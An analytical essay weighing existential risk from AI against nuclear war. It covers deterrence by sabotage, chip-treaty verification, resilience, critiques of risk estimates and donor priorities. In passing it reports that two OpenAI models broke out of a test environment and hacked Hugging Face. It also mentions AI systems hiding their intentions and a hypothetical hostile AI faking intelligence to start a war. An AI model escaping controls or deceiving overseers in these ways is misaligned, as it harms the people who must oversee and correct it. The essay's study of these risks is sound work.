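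They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps by developing weapons that made their nuclear forces useless. Its rivals would also fear that it might lose control of the system. Either fear would give them a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has a reason not to try.

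The sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Their main example of such a provocation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers.

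*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation, and compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Preemption avoids the difficulty of deterring an escaped AI because it threatens people who still have something to lose, but it has to succeed before the dangerous system exists.

Governments would also have to see what their rivals were doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States mistaking Chinese chip purchases for a race to superintelligence when China was only planning a national cloud service. An attack based on that mistake could start a war. A government could also miss a real breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less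 computing infrastructure than its American rivals, so counting chips might not have given them enough warning. Arnold fears that each side might then strike first because it expected the other to, much as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. Developers can return to a saved version of a model if a training run goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

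The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If losing the project is the worst that can happen, a government that thinks it has a one in five chance of finishing before its rivals can stop it may as well try. To deter it, rivals have to threaten some further punishment, and MIRI points out that this makes escalation much more dangerous.

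Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from attack would be expensive and would slow it down, and that refusing inspections would reveal a government's intentions. They think few governments would race regardless of the consequences if they expected rivals to respond firmly. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines, since the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what it would do. They answer critics who think an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years.

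Ambiguity may be less useful for automated research than for the power grid, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while automated research could grow gradually out of ordinary programming. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan to obtain them circular, because governments would threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage was justified.

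*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that cheaper computing will probably make any such regime temporary. It also warns that governments under threat would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, because a frightened government could attack a rival's data centres with or without a doctrine for doing so. But they also suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it had no other way to stop its rivals. Deterring an AI project by threatening a nuclear power would reduce the danger from AI partly by increasing the risk of nuclear war.

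MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That is closer to nuclear arms control, which limits materials and weapons long before anyone uses them.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, give states a strategic advantage and could cause global harm.

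The same works acknowledge that the comparison has limits. AI is mostly software, changes much faster than nuclear technology did, and is controlled by private companies. Governments would find it hard to verify an agreement, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded them that the danger is real. Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, but most conclude that governments should not simply copy it.

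Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, because people can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection as the Baruch Plan.

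This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that nuclear controls would work for AI. Hatz also included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so we can't tell from the 43 works how many researchers consider the comparison useless.

In one of the more hopeful works, Mauricio Baker concludes from nuclear experience that governments could make AI treaties manageable to verify if they focused on chips and prepared early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

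### Chips and data centres as the counterpart to uranium

Koopmanschap and Barten divide chip control into three tasks: tracking new chips, making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, and finding hidden chips. They think governments could already manage the first two. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre and, as a last resort, cut off the site's power.

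Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

The table shows why the size of a site matters. Size is given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column gives the time needed for 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. These times assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

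| Chips at the site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Detection by satellite | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Mostly reliable | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Poor | Nearly 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Practically impossible | 8 years |

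These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A treaty would be easier to enforce if it banned only the largest training runs. Proposals have set the limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By one estimate, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in a month, while a site with 100,000 would need more than nine months to exceed the highest. But the limit would have to fall over time because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb is still several kilograms.

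Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to learn what it is doing. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, when they had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that no accepted measurement can yet show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

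Measuring how a data centre uses its chips is a more realistic aim. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they compute;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that compare a site's power use with the work it has declared;
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
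- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Any one of the six verification methods, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself, and anyone cheating would have to evade every method in use. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers have solved a long list of problems.

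Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most important for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. After those five and a half to eight years, more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful because inspectors inside data centres could often make up for missing technology. American and Russian officers inspected each other's missile bases for years under New START. But an inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them and take them away, which isn't possible with a missile, so AI inspections would need stronger protection for secrets.

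Export controls could provide practice at verifying an arms control agreement for AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspections, guided video tours of data centres, and a test that times how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The test can't find chips that nobody has registered.

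So verification looks feasible for very large data centres if governments want it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how to respond to a detected violation and how rivals would check each other's enforcement.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that trying to stop the spread of AI is the wrong approach. It favors resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main response to catastrophic risk. It also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

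The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. If everyone relied on keeping a dangerous model secret, one leak would remove the protection. A failure in one place would matter less if laboratories screened orders for synthetic DNA, hospitals watched for new diseases and companies could make vaccines quickly.

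Kapoor also objects to extraordinary measures on principle. In passages that Downes quotes, he says such measures restrict activity because of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. He concedes that resilience requires action from many more people and organisations than non-proliferation does. He and Narayanan think slow, ineffective government is one reason resilience has received so little investment.

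The case for resilience is strong when people misuse AI that is already widely available, because a treaty can't recall copied files. The case is weaker if humans lose control of AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure, one of which explicitly assumes that AI remains under human control. Vaccines and backup power would still help against a moderately capable rogue system, but they might achieve little against one that could find new attacks faster than people could repair the damage.

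No shelter programme could save a city from a direct nuclear hit, so governments could not rely on resilience alone. But deterrence did depend on one kind of resilience, second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this lesson to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Although neither plan would restrain an AI that had already escaped, making it less dangerous to be second would give governments less reason to race or to attack a rival's data centres.

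### A dilemma for those who rank AI first

Many people who think AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons also want a treaty to control it. If inspectors could control chips as well as they control uranium, AI's lack of restraints would be a political failure that governments could correct, which would weaken one argument for treating AI as an exception. If such controls can't work, that argument is stronger, but there is less reason to spend years negotiating a treaty.

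Ranking AI above nuclear weapons is consistent with thinking that arms control could work for AI, because the present danger depends on the controls that already exist. A treaty that took effect in 2033 could not stop a system that escaped in 2030. MIRI can therefore rank AI first and also believe that limits on chips would work. It would be inconsistent only if it also claimed that arms control can never restrain AI.

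Arms control may also work for large AI systems but not for small ones. Governments could plausibly control a training run that needs 100,000 chips, but not a copied model running on a hundred chips in a shipping container. As training becomes cheaper, more of the danger will come from sites too small for inspectors to find, and the case for treating AI as an exception will grow stronger.

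## Do critics show that the ranking is inconsistent?

People who rank AI above nuclear weapons could be wrong without contradicting themselves. To show they are inconsistent, a critic has to find a rule they apply to one danger but not the other, or a policy they favor that their own probability estimates don't support.

### A double standard of evidence

Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, partly because nobody knows a scientific pathway from such a war to human extinction. Nobody has described a complete pathway for AI either, yet he put the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If a missing pathway lowers one estimate, it seems it should lower the other too.

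Four readers who spent seven weeks critiquing Ord's risk chapter thought his estimates relied too heavily on intuition and expert opinion. They doubted that anyone can make useful forecasts more than about five years ahead. They also imagined two people disagreeing about which risk to rank first. One picks AI because it has the highest probability and might give no warning. The other picks nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. Ord discusses all these considerations, but the readers objected that he gives no clear way to combine them, so people can stress whichever ones support the view they already hold.

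David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is harsher. He spent three years at an Oxford institute connected to effective altruism, under a contract that required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He told Pierson and Gibert in their podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* that any forecast mixes some truth with random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community, and that harder questions produce more noise. He thinks forecasts on questions this hard are almost all noise, so readers should nearly ignore them. He has also seen effective altruists collectively change their estimates of what will kill everyone by orders of magnitude, and he suspects that they are persuading one another.

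Thorstad says that he and the effective altruists he meets usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for existential risk from AI. They still differ in their "priors", the probabilities people start from before they look at evidence. He finds the idea that robots will kill everyone crazy, they find it plausible, and neither side can give further reasons. But he doesn't think existential risk in general is very high either, so his argument supports a lower estimate for AI without showing that nuclear war is the greater risk.

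The usual reply is that nobody can specify in advance how an adaptive opponent will win. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program much stronger than any human player. A spectator can predict that the child will lose without being able to predict Stockfish's moves, which would require being as good at chess as Stockfish. Nuclear explosions don't adapt, so researchers can list their effects and check whether each could kill everyone.

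Failing to find a way that a danger could kill everyone is stronger evidence against that danger when researchers were more likely to find one. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that a certain danger could kill everyone. Suppose also that, if it could, researchers would have had a 90 percent chance of finding out how by now. If they have found nothing, the probability should fall to about 1 percent. If they would have had only a 20 percent chance, it should fall only to about 8 percent. Someone can therefore consistently treat the lack of a known pathway to extinction as strong evidence about nuclear war and weak evidence about AI.

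But the calculation also supports Thorstad. Someone who began at 0.1 percent would end below 0.1 percent for either danger, because failing to find a pathway can never raise an estimate, so the high starting figure for AI needs its own justification. The 90 percent chance that nuclear researchers would have found a pathway if one existed may also be too high, since they took almost four decades to notice nuclear winter. At 50 percent, the estimate for nuclear war would fall only to about 5 percent.

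The chess comparison is fair when there is independent evidence that the opponent is stronger and when the game can be won. Stockfish meets both conditions, since it has beaten strong players many times and the rules of chess allow checkmate. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful child. Similarly, what a superintelligence could do depends on what the physical world allows. RAND's researchers examined those limits, which critics say has not been done for AI, and could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases.

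The claim becomes untestable when people answer every obstacle by saying that something smarter would find a way. A critic could point out that an AI would need technicians, then that it would have to reach remote islands, and get the same reply each time, so no discovery could count against the claim. Yudkowsky comes close to this in his later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He asks readers to imagine armies of drones searching everywhere for survivors, then adds that a superintelligence would quickly have access to much more dangerous technologies, which would take longer to explain.

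Researchers can still test parts of the claim, such as whether AI systems escape from controlled environments, hide what they are doing, or keep their own computers running without human help. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a library of AI models. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, takes this as a sign that AI is likely to pursue interests of its own. The incident is good evidence that such systems can get around controls, but it is no evidence about whether they could manage without people. Believers would be more convincing if they said what would lower their estimates, such as several generations of more capable systems that never evaded control.

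Academic publishing adds to the difference in evidence between the two risks. Nuclear winter has had decades of published models and rebuttals. Thorstad says two journals in a row rejected his critical paper on whether AI would seek power. One editor feared that even publishing a critique would lend the original arguments legitimacy. Thorstad also refuses to answer arguments that appear only on internet forums. This policy may be reasonable for a professional philosopher, but it leaves some of the best-known arguments about AI without the expert criticism nuclear winter has received.

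### A proven danger and a conjectured one

Nuclear weapons have killed many people and AI systems have not, which some critics think is enough to rank nuclear weapons higher. Nordhaus and Lynas (2025) wrote in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* that "no other risk to human societies remotely rivals nuclear warfare". They were arguing against people who rank climate change first, but their claim also covers AI. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's work on AI and extinction, calls nuclear war the more tangible concern.

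The journalist Sam Biddle complains that few people ask whether the Department of Defense's use of AI could end humanity, while accounts of how a language model could do so have remained vague. Some people speculate about a new bioweapon, and others about thousands of AI agents attacking vital infrastructure at once. Biddle compares the recent break-ins by AI agents to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it.

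Biddle's argument doesn't put nuclear weapons above AI, because he wants people to notice the danger of military AI. The route to extinction he describes, a war over the Chinese ship, is also no clearer than the ones he finds vague. He is right that current proposals may miss the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require the biggest AI companies to be able to disable their systems quickly. That ability would not have stopped the false report about the ship, because the chatbot had not gone rogue.

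Thorstad has a similar worry. He thinks lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation and made it harder to pass rules on fraud, fake pornography and military uses. One of his interviewers, Leah Pierson, answered that AI's other risks seem to get plenty of attention, and pointed to the many new academic jobs in AI ethics unrelated to extinction. Neither had measured whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about another.

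Michael Klare, who has written about nuclear weapons for decades, does not side with Biddle. He describes superintelligent AI as "a mathematical construct with its own aspirations and preferences" and expects it to feel no loyalty to the people who made it. Someone can take nuclear weapons very seriously and still fear rogue AI. Vermeer's view is also more mixed than his remark about tangible dangers suggests. He writes in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

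A danger can be real before it has killed anyone. In 1944, the physicists building the first nuclear weapon were right to worry about it, though none had yet exploded. Past deaths are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, which has never happened to humans. Hiroshima showed that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but the claim that a nuclear war could kill everyone is as much a conjecture as the same claim about AI.

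The critics' case is stronger for catastrophes that leave survivors. States already have the weapons and plans to kill hundreds of millions of people, so such a catastrophe could happen without any new invention. The superforecasters' median estimates fit this view, with nuclear weapons the more likely cause of catastrophe and AI the more likely cause of extinction.

### Nuclear attack or nuclear winter

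Security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the comparison itself. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), they argue that people who liken AI to nuclear war have the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack in mind. They consider this early Cold War analogy misleading because it ignores what scientists later learned about nuclear weapons. They think AI is more like nuclear winter, in which the damage spreads through connected systems in complex ways that are hard to predict. Their examples of AI's harms include disinformation that destroys trust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that weaken democratic debate.

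Two dangers can deserve equal priority even if they work differently. The one-sentence Center for AI Safety statement that critics object to names pandemics as well as nuclear war, and a pandemic spreads over months.

Famine could kill more people than any other effect of a nuclear war, so the comparison with nuclear winter doesn't make AI less frightening either.

The comparison matters for how people could respond. Societies may have time to notice and repair gradual damage, as they can when false stories spread online. They would have much less time if a capable AI hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped. Harari's AI bureaucrats are a good example of gradual damage. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is not, because unlike soot, it would look for ways around the people trying to stop it. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe a different danger from the one that most people who rank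 AI first have in mind, and a society could face both.

The critics are more persuasive about how the nuclear analogy affects governments. They warn that it could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous features of the nuclear arms race. People who fear AI could make it more dangerous by spreading the belief that the first country with superintelligence will win everything.

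### Risking nuclear war to stop AI

The most serious charge about policy concerns Yudkowsky's 2023 demand that governments put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticized him for asking people to fear a hypothetical AI disaster more than the nuclear war his policy might cause.

Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a clarification two days after the article appeared in TIME, saying he had never suggested using nuclear weapons. He wanted a group of countries to ban large training runs and to be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre with a conventional airstrike, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He agreed that enforcing a treaty against a country that had not signed it would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi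 reactor as a precedent. That is not a close precedent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Yudkowsky holds to the policy in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he imagines North Korea building a secret data centre with stolen chips. He says the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. He argues that clear warnings make war less likely, and suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he misread Britain's polite diplomatic language. He also describes the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons as one of the great triumphs since the Second World War.

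Whether the trade makes sense depends on three quantities: the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody acts, the share of that danger that the action would remove, and the chance that the action starts a nuclear war. If a full nuclear war would kill 80 percent of humanity, as in the worst case of the famine study, the action saves lives on average only when

chance of extinction from AI × share removed > added chance of nuclear war × 0.8.

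The table gives the largest increase worth accepting in the chance of a full nuclear war. It treats Ord's estimate as though it were entirely extinction risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | If the action removes all of the danger | If it removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% (Ord) | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 16% |
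| 90% (MIRI's leaders put it higher) | Any | 28% |

Yudkowsky's policy follows from his probability estimates. If the existential risk from AI is 90 percent, a strike that removed only a quarter of it would justify accepting more than a one in four chance of a full nuclear war. To support the same strike, a superforecaster with the group's median estimate would have to be almost certain that it wouldn't start such a war. Most people who rank AI first have estimates between these two, so the ranking alone doesn't commit them to Yudkowsky's policy.

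The table counts only people alive today. Those who also count future generations, and who expect humanity to recover from a nuclear war, would accept a higher risk of one. So would anyone who expected a smaller war. If the war killed 1 percent of humanity, the limits in the table would be 80 times as high, capped at 100 percent.

Other considerations lower the limits. Destroying one data centre may only delay a project, as MIRI's own war games suggest, so even the assumption that it removes a quarter of the danger could be optimistic. Intelligence about a secret site could also be wrong, and if half of such reports were false, the limits would halve. A critic of Yudkowsky's plan has suggested that a hostile AI might fake evidence of a hidden data centre to start a war.

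The same critic thinks there is less than a 1 percent chance that Americans would comply if China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States banned AI research within six months. The threat might even speed up the research and move it to protected sites. He adds that a world frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war would also be willing to try sanctions, cut off chip supplies and spend huge sums on safety research. Yudkowsky could answer that he would use force only after diplomacy had failed, but a threat that makes the other side work faster would raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

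Two readers who discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* online disagreed about what a 1 percent risk would justify. One thought Yudkowsky's proposals would be "deranged" at that level but right at 50 percent or more. The other replied that 1 percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. That is a sound argument for research, but research doesn't risk a nuclear war. At 1 percent, a strike that removed the whole danger would justify at most a 1.25 percent chance of a full nuclear war. The first reader also worried that a long ban would delay medical advances, a harm that the table leaves out.

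### Where the next dollar should go

Being sure that AI is more dangerous does not settle where to give money. Donors cut back on nuclear work at a bad time. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the field's philanthropic funding, announced in 2021 that it would leave.

MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that its nuclear programme was always temporary and that a review concluded it would miss its goals. MacArthur did not give AI as its reason for ending the programme. The foundation committed a last $30 million for 2021 to 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the main goal had been to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The association had received MacArthur grants, so it was not a neutral observer. Still, few people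 would have expected any charity to achieve that goal in ten years, and missing it is weak evidence about whether more modest nuclear work is worth funding.

Funding also fell by less than 45 percent, because other donors arrived. Toma (2022) estimated that the gap from 2024 would be around $5 million a year once new funders were counted, though she thought filling it would still leave nuclear security badly neglected. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, estimated that total philanthropic funding fell from about $50 million a year to about $35 million.

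In April 2025 several funders started a joint programme with up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Nearly 500 applicants answered its first call for proposals, and 12 of them shared $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the promising proposals totalled more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that amount. Founders Pledge and Longview, which both have close ties to effective altruism, helped start the programme, so people in a movement known for ranking AI first have helped replace MacArthur's money.

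Governments spend far more, but mostly on the weapons themselves. AFP's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026) reports that the nine nuclear states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. That is over 20,000 times what the 12 projects received.

AI safety has richer backers than nuclear risk reduction. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the non-profit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. That grant may cover more than one year, but it is as large as a year of philanthropic spending on nuclear risk. Stan estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, but says it depends on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed its shares.

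Chen warns that many of these donors have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could wipe out a large part of the funding. One commenter on his notes thought this might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would also do much less good if AI had stalled. That reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear work, because a fall in AI shares wouldn't make nuclear war less likely.

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its money among them in proportion to their size. This follows if each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it, because the benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending on it. A risk five times as large as another should get the next dollar until it has received five times as much money, and after that the smaller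 risk should.

Donors give $35 million a year to nuclear work. The next dollar should go to nuclear risk once AI safety receives more than $175 million a year by the superforecasters' ratio of 5 to 1, or more than $3.5 billion by Ord's ratio of 100 to 1. If an eighth of the expected $40 billion, or $5 billion, reached AI safety each year, even a donor who fully accepted Ord's estimates would have reason to give the next dollar to nuclear work.

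This result depends on leaving out governments. One rough guess is that governments' nuclear work reduces the risk as much as $1 billion a year of well-directed spending would. Counting it would raise the two thresholds to about $5 billion and $100 billion, so AI would remain the better use of the next dollar for much longer. Ord's rule is about the whole world's spending, so the calculation should include governments. A donor might still leave them out if charities can do things that governments won't, such as criticising official nuclear policy.

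The rule also assumes that the two dangers are equally easy to reduce. The readers who spent seven weeks on Ord's chapter objected that he hardly tries to estimate how easy each one is to reduce. They thought AI might be the harder problem, because nobody can explain precisely how an AI disaster would happen. By their reasoning, a smaller danger could deserve priority even when it isn't neglected, if people know what to do about it.

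Longtermists may want to give AI extra weight, but that weight shrinks if existential risk stays high in later centuries. Thorstad says the argument works only if risk falls by four or five orders of magnitude within 10 or 20 centuries and then stays low. Some effective altruists expect a safe superintelligence to achieve this. The longest written defence of that idea Thorstad has found is an online comment of a paragraph or two.

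Vasco Grilo criticises the ranking from the other side, as he thinks even Ord's figure for nuclear war is far too high. Nuclear donations are $35 million a year, so under Ord's rule Grilo's ratio of 1.7 million to 1 would send each extra dollar to AI until AI spending reached about $60 trillion a year, roughly half of world output. If Grilo is right, preventing extinction is a poor reason to fund nuclear work, however neglected, and its supporters should instead point to the millions or billions of lives a war could take.

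Donors can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing particular projects. One researcher who works on nuclear risk agrees that AI safety should get more money in total than nuclear issues. But he argues that so few people are preparing to feed the world without normal sunlight that the next dollar spent on that work could do as much good as one spent on AI safety.
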